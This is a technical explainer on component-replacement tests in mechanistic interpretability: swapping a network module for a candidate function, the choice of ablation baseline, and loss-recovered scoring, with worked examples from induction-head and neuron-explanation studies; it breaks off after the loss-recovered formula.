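# Component-replacement tests in neural networks: checking what a module computes by swapping in a substitute

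## What a replacement test is

A component-replacement test checks a claim about what one part of a trained neural network computes. The experimenter writes the claim as a function, replaces only that part with the function, and measures how much the network's outputs change. If the claim is right, they should barely change. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine-learning research that tries to recover readable algorithms from the numbers a network learns in training. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah compares this task to recovering source code from a compiled program, except that for a neural network no source code ever existed.

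Claims of this sort need checking because a plausible account can be false. Typically a researcher collects the inputs that most activate a neuron, notices what they have in common, and names the neuron after it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, cites a case where this approach went wrong. People found dramatically different meanings for the same directions in the internal space of the language model BERT, depending on which collection of text the examples came from. One way to test an account is to swap it into the network.

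### The parts of a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually predicts the next one. For each token, the network holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector begins as a learned code for the token, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, layer 2's contribution can still affect layer 20 directly. Olah points out that this effectively creates hidden connections between parts of the network many layers apart.

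Attention heads move information from one token position to another. From the residual stream a head computes two vectors per position, a query and a key, and compares every query with every key. The result is the attention pattern, which Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, write in the standard form

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

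where the rows of $Q$ and $K$ are the queries and keys, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that falls on position $j$. In models that generate text from left to right, the weights on later positions are zero. The head also computes a third vector per position, the value $v_j$. Its output at position $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, which passes through one more matrix and joins the residual stream. A claim about a head may therefore cover the pattern alone or the whole output. The induction head is a well-known example: its attention goes to an earlier occurrence of the current token, one step further on, and it copies what it finds there. After a text that contains "Harry Potter", a second "Harry" leads such a head to raise the probability of "Potter".

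A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get the output. The numbers that come out of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons.

At the end, a matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The usual measure of performance is cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. The natural logarithm gives a loss in nats, so a probability of 0.25 means a loss of 1.39 nats. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so an average of 3 nats means a perplexity of about 20, the same as guessing evenly among 20 tokens. A rise of 0.1 nats in the average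 loss increases perplexity by about 10.5%, whatever the starting loss.

### The swap in notation

Let $x$ be an input and $f$ the whole network. Call the part under test the module, $m$: an attention head, a feed-forward layer, a single neuron. Write $u$ for everything upstream that produces the module's input, and $D$ for everything downstream of it. Then

$$f(x) = D(m(u(x)),\, x)$$

The second $x$ is there because the output depends on more than the module. The residual stream carries information past the module, and other heads in the same layer also contribute to the output.

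The claim is that $m$ computes some candidate function $g$. A substitute that carries out $g$ goes into the module's place, which gives the swapped model

$$f_g(x) = D(g(u(x)),\, x)$$

and the test compares $f_g(x)$ with $f(x)$ over many inputs from a dataset, for example by the rise in loss or by the distance between the two sets of output probabilities. Sometimes $g$ takes the raw text instead of $u(x)$, because the claim is about words and not about vectors. The swap works in the same way. What the experimenter may not do is retrain $D$ afterwards, since $D$ could then adapt to a poor substitute and the agreement would no longer count in favour of the claim.

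A check that takes less compute is to run $g$ and $m$ on the same inputs, without changing the network, and report how well they correlate. Hayes and colleagues use both measures, calling the activity comparison correlative and the replacement causal. The two measures can disagree because correlation ignores scale and offset. For example, $g = m/2 + 3$ correlates perfectly with $m$, but $D$ receives the wrong number on nearly every input. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, therefore fit a multiplier and a constant to their predicted activations before inserting them.

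A worse problem than scale is that a correlation weighs errors by their size rather than by their effect on the network's output. Suppose that a module writes along two directions of the residual stream, that 99% of the variance in its output lies along one of them, and that later layers use only the other. A substitute that reproduces the large component and drops the small one accounts for 99% of the variance but loses everything the later layers use. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, distinguish information that a neuron encodes from information that the network uses, and they regard interventions on the model as critical for telling them apart. Conversely, $g$ may be wrong in ways that make no difference to $D$, in which case the swapped model does well even though the substitute correlates badly with the module. A replacement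 test checks only the part of the module's behaviour that affects the model's outputs on the inputs in the dataset.

The result of a replacement test depends on which inputs it uses. Oikarinen and Weng zeroed the neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time and recorded the effect of each on accuracy and loss. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for about 1.5% of its total impact, and the top 10% for about 31%. A description that fits a neuron's strongest responses can therefore leave most of its effect unexplained, and running the test on ordinary inputs covers the rest of that effect.

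### Ablation and patching

Ablation also replaces the module's output, but makes no claim about the function the module computes. The experimenter overwrites $m(u(x))$ with zero, with the module's average output, or with its output on another input drawn at random (resampling), and observes what the model then gets wrong. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) gives an example from convolutional networks, an older architecture for images. With the detector for right-facing heads and necks removed, the model misclassifies animals that face right. This is good evidence that the detector matters for such pictures, but weaker evidence about what it computes, because removing a detector of right-facing snouts, say, might cause much the same errors.

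A replacement test still needs ablation as a baseline. If the outputs hardly depend on $m$ for the inputs tested, any substitute will pass, even a constant. A swap that increases the loss by 0.01 nats is a good result if ablation increases it by 1 nat, but is meaningless if ablation also increases it by only 0.01 nats.

In activation patching, the experimenter copies an internal activation from one run of the network into another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates this with the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If copying an activation from the Italian run into the French one moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment doesn't test for information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. The copied value is deliberately wrong for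 the current input, and the experimenter looks for a change in the output. In a replacement test, the inserted value is supposed to be right for the current input, so the output should not change if the claim about what the module computes is correct.

### What can take the module's place

Some substitutes are executable functions written by a person or a program, such as a formula, a few lines of code, or a hand-made set of weights. The substitute is then the claim about the module in executable form, so a failed swap is direct evidence against that claim, provided the code does what its writer intended. An English description can also serve as a substitute if a language model turns it into predicted activations, but the swap may then fail because the language model predicted badly, even if the description is right.

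Another kind of substitute is a network trained to imitate the module. The main example is the transcoder, a wide network with few units active at a time, which researchers train to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses a variant that spans several layers. Close agreement after the swap shows that the imitation is faithful on the data tested, but it doesn't show what the layer computes, because the imitation is also a trained network whose units someone still has to interpret. Researchers hope that these sparsely active units are easier to interpret than the original neurons.

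The experimenter can also do without a written $g$ and borrow the module's own output on another input. Suppose the claim is that the output depends only on some property $\varphi(x)$, such as whether the sentence so far is a question. For any other input $x'$ with $\varphi(x') = \varphi(x)$, the activation $m(u(x'))$ ought to serve as well as the original one, and the swapped model is

$$D(m(u(x')),\, x)$$

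Causal scrubbing is a systematic procedure of this kind. It has the advantage that the inserted value is always one the module produces on some input, which is not guaranteed for the output of a rough program. However, the swap tests only what the module's output depends on, not how the output varies with it. For example, a head that signals questions with a large number and a head that signals them with a small number would both pass. If $\varphi$ is the same for all inputs, the claim is that nothing about the input matters, and the procedure reduces to ablation by resampling.

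### From hand-built neurons to ablation scoring

OpenAI's work on InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, included an early attempt to test an explanation of part of a network by rebuilding that part. Some of InceptionV1's neurons respond to curves at particular orientations. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the weights leading to these neurons and found that edge filters feed into neurons that detect short lines, which feed into the curve neurons. They then built their own network on the same plan, using a small Python program to set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Olah had already presented the result in 2020 as a "clean room reimplementation", the software term for rebuilding a program without copying its code. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called the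 ability to write weights by hand "a very high standard" of understanding. He said the largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models of the time had hundreds of billions.

This was a replacement test in the strict sense only if the hand-made neurons ran inside InceptionV1, and published accounts disagree on whether they did. Cammarata and colleagues present a side-by-side comparison. They gave the hand-made and natural neurons the same synthetic curves, and the hand-made neurons' responses approximated those of the natural neurons across a range of radii and orientations. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the same procedure and mentions no insertion into InceptionV1. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by contrast, credits Cammarata and colleagues with substituting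 hand-made parts for those of the curve detector.

The side-by-side result compares $g$ with $m$ and does not involve $D$. It is strong evidence that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) adds some evidence that the algorithm is not unique to one network, as it describes a similar progression from lines to curves in an image transformer. Neither finding establishes that InceptionV1's later layers would work equally well with the hand-made signal. There was some reason to doubt that they would, because the artificial detectors handled colour and texture less well, and clean synthetic curves barely test for that.

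With Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the substitute did go into the network. The lecture notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure. The network under test was GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4, a much larger model, received passages on which a given neuron was highly active, together with the activations, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A language model in the role of simulator then received only the description and some new text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. Call these predictions $s(x)$, and let $\mu$ be the neuron's average activation. The ablation score is

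$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(D(s(x), x),\, f(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(D(\mu, x),\, f(x)\big)\right]}$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averaged over token positions. It measures how far apart two probability distributions are by comparing each with their midpoint. Despite its name, the score is the result of a replacement test. The numerator uses the substitute activations predicted from the description, and ablation is used only for the baseline in the denominator. A perfect description scores 1, one that does only as well as the neuron's average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. If the JSD is 0.006 with the predicted activations and 0.010 with the neuron's average, the score is 0.4.

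Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly reported the correlation between predicted and real activations, after finding that it tracked the ablation score reasonably well. OpenAI noted when announcing the work that the descriptions cover what a neuron responds to but not its downstream effects, so even a perfect score would leave those effects unexplained. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might advance a count of sentences. Both accounts predict the same activations and therefore produce the same substitute, so this kind of swap can't distinguish them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) later introduced scores that take less compute, including one that rates how interpretable the effects of an intervention are.

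Huang and colleagues objected that English descriptions are often vague, and suggested that an existing formalism with a precise meaning, such as a programming language, might be better. Since then, researchers have moved towards executable substitutes, such as the Python programs that Hayes and colleagues substituted for attention heads, and towards trained substitutes that replace all of a model's feed-forward layers at once.

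## Turning a claim about a module into a substitute

"This head attends to the previous token" is a common kind of claim about a language model, but it is too vague to run as code. To build a substitute from it, a tester has to settle several details it leaves open, and each decision changes what a good result would mean.

The example comes from *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, which studied a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers. Inspection of the attention patterns showed that a first-layer head, labelled 0.0, mostly attended to the previous token, but there were exceptions. On "to" it sometimes attended to the current token, and from "Barcelona" it put substantial weight on the marker that opens every text. After "a" it attended two tokens back. In "I've", where the apostrophe took up two tokens, it skipped both and attended from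 "ve" to "I".

### Scope

Whether those exceptions count against the claim depends on which inputs it covers, which outputs the substitute is supposed to preserve, and how detailed the claim is.

The researchers tested only contexts that ended in a token from a fixed list. The list contained tokens after which a simple repetition rule (what followed this token before will follow it again) predicted better, on average, than general statistics about which token follows which. The filter used only the last token of the context, not the token that came next, so it could not favour examples where the model happened to do well. Restricting the data this way tests a weaker claim, which excludes all other tokens. The same hypotheses scored worse when the researchers tested them on all tokens.

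The tester also has to specify which uses of the module's output the substitute should preserve. Head 0.0 writes to the residual stream, where any second-layer head and the final conversion into logits can use its output. The claim in this case concerned only one use, the keys of the model's two induction heads. A substitute could work for those keys and still disrupt anything else the head contributes.

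As for detail, the strictest version of the claim is a fixed attention pattern:

$$P_{i,\,i-1} = 1, \qquad P_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ for } j \neq i-1$$

Even this is incomplete, because the first token has no predecessor. Its weight has to go to its own position, the only one available.

A looser version lets the weights vary with position but not with the words. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, describe such patterns with two lists of fitted numbers:

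$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha(j) + \rho(i-j)\big)}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp\big(\alpha(k) + \rho(i-k)\big)} \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

Here $\alpha$ is a preference for particular positions in the text, and $\rho$ is a preference for particular distances. A previous-token head has a large $\rho(1)$. Raising $\alpha(1)$ as well sends some of the attention to the opening marker, much as head 0.0 does. But no choice of $\alpha$ and $\rho$ can reproduce the exceptions for "to" and "a", because those exceptions depend on the words.

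A third version does take the words into account. The researchers who studied head 0.0 wrote a short rule that sorts positions into typical and atypical. A position is atypical if the previous token is "a", "an" or part of a quotation mark, or if the current token is "to" or a full stop. They then claimed that the head's attention pattern matters only through this label. This change raised the score of their account of the whole induction mechanism from 86% to 89% of loss recovered, on a scale where ablation scores 0% and the original model 100%. Whether a head with a list of exceptions should still be called a previous-token head is partly a matter of taste, but the 89% applies only to the description that includes the exceptions.

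### Interface

A substitute's interface is what it takes as input and what it returns to the network. The input can be the raw text or the module's own input, the vectors in the residual stream. The Python programs of Hayes and colleagues take a sentence and return an attention matrix, whereas transcoders take the model's internal vectors.

The choice makes little difference for a head in the first layer, because its input contains little more than the tokens and their positions, but it matters a great deal for an induction head. In the standard account, an induction head finds its target because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has already marked each position with the token before it. A program that works from raw text can search for the earlier occurrence directly, so it does the work of both heads and replaces $m(u(x))$ as a whole. If it passes, that is evidence about what the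 induction head and everything before it compute together, but not evidence that the matching happens inside the head.

The other half of the interface is what the substitute supplies. The strict pattern $P$ replaces only the attention weights. With $v_j$ for the value at position $j$ and $W_O$ for the head's output matrix, the swapped head writes

$$W_O \sum_j P_{ij}\, v_j = W_O\, v_{i-1}$$

and both $v_{i-1}$ and $W_O$ still come from the trained network. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran this swap on two-layer attention-only transformers and reported the result in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference that came from ablating the head. This is strong evidence about where the head attends, but it has no bearing on what the head copies from there. A head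 that passes on the identity of the previous token and a head that passes on only whether that token has a capital letter could both score 99%.

The same holds for any module that works in stages. Suppose $m(h) = b(a(h))$, where $h = u(x)$ is the module's input, and the substitute replaces only the first stage $a$ with a candidate $\hat a$. The test then compares

$$D\big(b(\hat a(h)),\, x\big) \quad \text{with} \quad D\big(b(a(h)),\, x\big)$$

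Both sides of the comparison use the trained stage $b$, so it cannot test any claim about $b$. To test the full previous-token claim, including the copying, the tester would also have to supply the written vector, for instance from a table with one entry for each possible previous token.

If a substitute leaves too much of the original computation in place, the test may not check the claim at all. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* points out that keeping head 0.0 intact and removing every other input to the induction heads' keys would show only that the keys rely on this head, not that the head attends to the previous token. Testing the claim about attention required separating the previous position's contribution from those of all other positions.

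### Units and scale

A substitute based on a correct claim can still fail if its values are in the wrong units. Attention weights have a natural scale because each row must sum to 1, but the code may let the tester insert a pattern either before or after softmax. Suppose the tester writes a 1 for the previous token and a 0 for every other token, then inserts these numbers before softmax. At position 300, the previous token receives a weight of only $e/(e+299)$, or about 0.9%. The substitute is then nearly uniform attention, and the tester would learn nothing about the head from its failure.

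Most other internal quantities have no natural units. If a neuron uses the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone, multiplying its activation by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 does not change the function the network computes. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) uses this fact to criticize a popular method for choosing which units to replace with constants, which picks the units whose activations vary least. After random rescalings that left the network's function unchanged, the method's choices overlapped with its earlier ones about as much as random choices would. The values inside an attention head can also be rescaled freely, because $W_O$ can undo the change. A claim such as "the head writes a strong signal" is therefore usable only once the tester fixes the size of the signal in this particular network.

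A substitute usually needs a scale fitted to recorded activations. The fit can involve only a multiplier and a constant, or much more. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave a language model a description of each transcoder unit and had it rate from 0 to 10 how active the unit should be. The ratings overstated high activations by orders of magnitude, so Paulo and Belrose applied quantile normalisation, which reshapes each unit's predictions to match the distribution of its real activations. This corrects the scale, but it also gives the substitute information that the description never contained, such as how often the unit is active. Anything fitted is part of the candidate, and a tester should report it as such.

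### The remainder

Head 0.0 doesn't put all its weight on the previous token, so its real output differs from $W_O v_{i-1}$. Call the gap the remainder, $r(h) = m(h) - g(h)$. Since the attention weights sum to 1, the remainder at position $i$ for the strict previous-token claim is

$$r_i = W_O \sum_{j \neq i-1} A_{ij}\,(v_j - v_{i-1})$$

The remainder is small if the head puts little attention on tokens other than the previous one, or if those tokens' values resemble the previous token's value. For example, if a head puts 80% of its attention on the previous token and 20% on the opening marker, the remainder is $0.2\,W_O(v_1 - v_{i-1})$.

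The tester has to decide what to do with the remainder. In the table, $\bar r$ is its average over a dataset and $h'$ is the module's input on some other text.

| Treatment of the remainder | Value inserted | What agreement would support |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | $g(h)$ | The candidate is enough by itself |
| Averaged | $g(h) + \bar r$ | The candidate is enough, apart from a constant |
| Resampled | $g(h) + r(h')$ | What the candidate misses carries nothing useful about this input |
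| Added back | $g(h) + r(h) = m(h)$ | Nothing |

Dropping the remainder is the strictest treatment, and sometimes unfairly strict. If the head always adds roughly the same vector by attending to the opening marker, later layers may rely on that vector even though it carries no information. Replacing the remainder with its average restores the vector. An appendix to the original description of *causal scrubbing* recommends rewriting the output as prediction plus error, then claiming that only the prediction matters. The test of that claim takes the error from another input, so the error keeps its usual size and variability but no longer depends on the current text. If the candidate has missed something that later layers use, this swap will increase the loss.

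A remainder's size is a poor guide to its cost, for the same reason that correlation is. For small errors, Asiaee approximates the cost of a replacement by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta\right], \qquad \delta = g(h) - m(h)$$

where $\nabla$ and $H$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the module's output.

The test of head 0.0 resampled the remainder. At each position, the previous token's value came from the real text, while the attention weights and all the other values came from a second, unrelated text. This recovered 79% of the loss, compared with Scherlis's 99%, but the two numbers don't measure the same thing. Scherlis set the weight on the previous token to exactly 1 and left the induction heads' other inputs alone. In the 79% experiment, the previous-token signal was the only information from the real text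 that reached the induction heads' keys, so the score also reflects the removal of whatever other heads contribute to those keys. The baselines differ too. Scherlis measured recovery against ablating the previous-token head, while the 79% experiment measured it against resampling the induction heads themselves.

Adding the exact remainder back is a special case, because the candidate cancels out:

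$$D\big(g(h) + [m(h) - g(h)],\, x\big) = D\big(m(h),\, x\big) = f(x)$$

This holds for every $g$. A substitute based on the claim that head 0.0 attends to the *next* token would match equally well, and so would one that always returns zero. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, make such a correction when they use transcoders to study a single prompt. The corrected model reproduces the original outputs exactly. Without any correction, their best substitute for the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model gave the same most likely token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They warn that the exact match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar construction to an image generator. The match there holds, up to rounding, for the one prompt and processing step whose activations the researchers stored.

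The correction is still useful if $r$ is frozen at its value for one prompt. The experimenter can then perturb an earlier activation and compare how the corrected and original models respond. The candidate no longer cancels, since $g$ responds to the perturbation and $r$ doesn't. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, nonetheless object that patching a substitute input by input partly defeats the goal of reproducing the model's mechanism. That seems right for a replacement test, because a correction that needs the module's real output on every new input can't replace the module.

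### Obtaining the candidate

So far the candidate has been a simple formula. For most modules, a candidate is harder to find, and the methods for finding one miss different things.

One can read it off the weights. The two-layer model above adds a code for each position to the input of the queries and keys. Write $e_i$ for the token's part of that input, $p_i$ for the position's part, and $W$ for the query and key matrices combined. Apart from rescaling steps, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is then

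$$(e_i + p_i)^{\top} W (e_j + p_j) = p_i^{\top} W p_j + e_i^{\top} W e_j + e_i^{\top} W p_j + p_i^{\top} W e_j$$

If $p_i^{\top} W p_j$ peaks sharply at $j = i-1$, the weights favour the previous token regardless of the text. Someone who examined only the positions would miss the exceptions for "to" and "a", which are in the terms that contain $e$.

Deeper in a network the inputs are messier, and reading weights requires simplifying assumptions. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the probability of words already in the text when earlier layers are about to repeat them. They multiplied the relevant matrices, assuming that the head attends to a single position, which holds information about a single token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. In real text, among cases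 where the head attended strongly, the figure was 78.2%. The figures agree well, but they had to test the head on real text to learn this, and they acknowledge that their similar analysis of the head's attention doesn't fully match its real behaviour.

A tester can also strip the module down, keeping the part of its computation that the claim covers and replacing the rest with its average. For head 0.0 this would keep $A_{i,i-1} W_O v_{i-1}$ with the real weight $A_{i,i-1}$. The stripped head still computes that weight as the original does, so a test can't reveal that this step is unexplained. McDougall and colleagues, who stripped their head down in this way, say they don't explain exactly when or how much it suppresses.

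Program search produces readable code, but it picks the program that fits best, and how well a program fits may have little to do with the reasoning behind it. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program that Hayes and colleagues found had been written for a different head, so its comments may describe what that other head does.

Researchers can train a substitute without first having a hypothesis about what the module does. A small network trained on the patterns of head 0.0 would presumably learn the exceptions for quotation marks along with the main rule. It would match the head closely, but researchers could remain unaware that the exceptions exist. A substitute that agrees with the module on ordinary text can also be fragile. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active units of trained substitutes before and after. They measured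 overlap as the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For transcoders of the language model Gemma 2 2B, the overlap averaged 0.57 across layers, and it fell to 0.31 when a language model rephrased the whole sentence. For GPT-2's transcoders, the figures were 0.79 and 0.54. Some of this instability may come from the models themselves, since GPT-2's predicted next token changed for 21% of the single-synonym edits. But an interpretation based on the units active for one wording may not hold for another. Very flexible substitutes also risk fitting almost anything.

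When the claim is a written description, a language model can act as a simulator and turn it into numbers, as in the neuron experiments of Bills and colleagues. The description "attends to the previous token" doesn't specify what happens at the first position or with split apostrophes, so a simulator would have to guess. If it guesses well, the description's score will partly reflect the simulator's own knowledge of language. The substitute may also contain trained parts. Paulo and Belrose simulated only how active each transcoder unit was, and kept the trained vectors that turn those activations into the layer's output. Even with those vectors, the result was about as bad as zeroing the layer's output.

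### Freezing the substitute and checking the code

Once the candidate exists, the tester should freeze it, including its scale, its treatment of the remainder and the list of inputs it covers. Data used to fit any of these can't also supply the final score. Li and colleagues, for example, estimated their fixed patterns on one set of texts and reported results on another. Data used to choose among candidates can't supply the final score either. Hayes and colleagues selected programs by their fit to held-out sentences, but those sentences came from the same collection of simple stories as the ones used to write the programs. The text on which they first measured perplexity came from that collection too. They describe that measurement as in-distribution and add tests on six question-answering datasets. Repeated revision also calls for fresh data. The account of the induction heads went from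 35% to 89% of loss recovered over several rounds, each revision based on the previous score, so the last figure needs confirming on text that played no part in those rounds.

The rest of the network has to stay frozen too, because a replacement test measures the immediate damage from the swap. Li and colleagues wanted to make training more efficient, not to explain the model, so they installed their fixed patterns halfway through training and let the model continue to learn. They found that the method of choosing heads that gave the lowest final perplexity was not the best predictor of the immediate damage from replacing a single head.

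The first swap should replace the module with an exact copy of itself, because the result is known in advance. This tests the intervention code, which is usually a hook that intercepts an activation while the network runs. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model that handles images and text, set its interventions to zero strength and confirmed before any analysis that the logits were unchanged to the last bit. The equivalent check in the induction-head experiments is to feed the same text into both inputs of the rewritten model, which recovers the original performance exactly. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a patch at a model's last layer that restores the correct output by mathematical necessity, and treats its perfect score as a check on the procedure, not a finding.

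Returning the stored activation unchanged is the weakest form of this check, because it bypasses most of the code that the real substitute will use. For head 0.0, a better check recomputes the attention pattern from the head's own queries and keys and inserts it where $P$ will go. The outputs should then agree up to rounding, but they won't if the pattern is inserted on the wrong side of softmax or shifted by one position. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a paper on steering a model's choice of language, suggests applying an edit, removing it, and checking that the model returns to its baseline, which would also catch a hook left behind by an earlier experiment.

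None of these checks detects a hook that never runs. In that case the outputs match perfectly whatever substitute the tester tries. Before trusting a swap that leaves the outputs unchanged, the tester should confirm that inserting zeros, or attention to a clearly wrong position, visibly changes them.

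## Measuring how much of the module's effect the substitute keeps

The simplest measure of a swap's effect is the change in the model's average loss, but this alone is little evidence of how good the substitute is. McDougall and colleagues subtracted each token's initial code from the residual stream of GPT-2 Small just after the first feed-forward layer, and the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044 nats. Later layers apparently get the token's identity from the feed-forward layer's output instead. Judged by average loss alone, a vector of zeros would therefore have passed as a substitute for the initial code at that point.

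A replacement test needs ablation as a baseline. But ablating a module still requires putting some value in place of its output, and the choice of value can change the score a great deal.

### Four ways to remove a module

Zero ablation assumes that zero carries no information for the later layers. The assumption is reasonable for a network trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero so later layers learn to work without them. In other networks, zero is an arbitrary value. If a neuron's activation always lies between 5 and 6, for example, zero is far outside the range the later layers were trained on.

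Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the dataset and keeps whatever is constant. If a dataset contains only questions, the average still carries the information that the text is a question. Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the mean is a good stand-in if the model's outputs depend roughly linearly on the module's output. Otherwise it can be a poor one. For example, a module that outputs −1 and +1 equally often has a mean of 0, which it never produces.

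Resample ablation replaces the module's output with its output on another input, so the inserted values vary as much as the real ones. This is one of the reasons given for using it in causal scrubbing. But the inserted values also carry information about the wrong input. Li and Janson give the example of a two-class classifier that depends entirely on one component. If the component's information disappeared, the classifier could do no better than give each class a probability of one half, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If the tester instead inserts a value from the other class, a fully confident classifier gives the correct class zero probability, and the loss is infinite. They call the loss of information deletion and the insertion of misleading information spoofing. A measurement of a module's importance should include only deletion.

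Their own method, optimal ablation, writes the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,D(a, x)\big)\big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution is from another. For the original probabilities $p_t$ and the altered ones $q_t$, it is $\sum_t p_t \ln(p_t/q_t)$, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In practice, the researchers look for the constant that does the least damage by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. No other ablation that ignores the current input can do less damage than the best constant, because the damage from such an ablation is an average over the constants it might write, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation is therefore spoofing.

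That extra damage can be most of the total. Li and Janson removed the attention heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small one at a time, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. If a component had exactly those ratios, a substitute that did 30% as much damage as optimal ablation would do 3% as much as zero ablation, 10% as much as mean ablation and 5% as much as resampling. A tester who removes modules by zeroing them would therefore report that the substitute keeps 97% of the module's effect, rather than the 70% measured against optimal ablation.

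Optimal ablation also assumes that some value is neutral for the later layers. Li and Janson acknowledge that no such value may exist if the component always conveys precise information. They also warn that a constant chosen to minimise damage might bring in mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task, although they think this unlikely when the task is complex.

### When the choice matters most

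The choice of ablation matters most when the experimenter replaces most of the network. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a language model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small and identified the neurons and attention channels that contribute most to each predicted token's logit. Replacing those components with zeros changed the prediction in 81% of cases, compared with 74% for means and 75% for resampled values. When Oskin kept only those components and replaced the others, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases under zero ablation, 5% under mean ablation and 3% under resampling.

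The figure under zero ablation is high mainly because of what zeroing removes, rather than the components that remained. Most of what this model writes at a position lowers the logit of the token it is about to predict, so removing it can leave that token with a higher logit than in the intact model. In a related experiment, Oskin kept only the token's own embedding at the position, and 12% of predictions stayed the same.

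The close agreement in the removal experiment is consistent with the large ratios that Li and Janson found, because Oskin counted how often the top token changed, while Li and Janson measured the size of the damage. Once the damage is large enough to change the top token, further damage doesn't affect Oskin's count, so a substitute's score should be based on the size of the damage instead.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) had already found the same sensitivity in published work on circuits, which are sets of components that researchers claim are responsible for a particular task. The seven studies they compared all used different methods. They then retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 for sentences like the one about Mary and John, scoring it by its share of the full model's logit difference between the right name and the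 wrong one. The original study had mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and reported 87%. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Cutting individual connections between components, instead of replacing whole outputs, gave much higher scores. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%.

Miller and colleagues argue that these disagreements are partly about what the circuit is supposed to do. Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection in the model carries positional information that is the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which leaves this information intact, but essential under zeroing, which removes it. Three automatic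 search methods had appeared to miss parts of the true circuit, but the reference answer assumed zero ablation while the searches used resampling. When they used resampling for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same ambiguity affects a test of a single module. Suppose zeroing a head raises the loss by 1 nat, but 0.9 nats of this comes from losing a constant vector that the head adds on every input. A substitute that ignores its input and always returns the head's average output then keeps 90% of the head's effect. Measured against mean ablation, the same substitute keeps none of it. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about how the head responds to its input.

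### Loss recovered and effect explained

Write $L_f$ for the original model's average loss, $L_g$ for the swapped model's, and $L_{\text{abl}}$ for the loss after ablation. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{abl}} - L_g}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_f}$$

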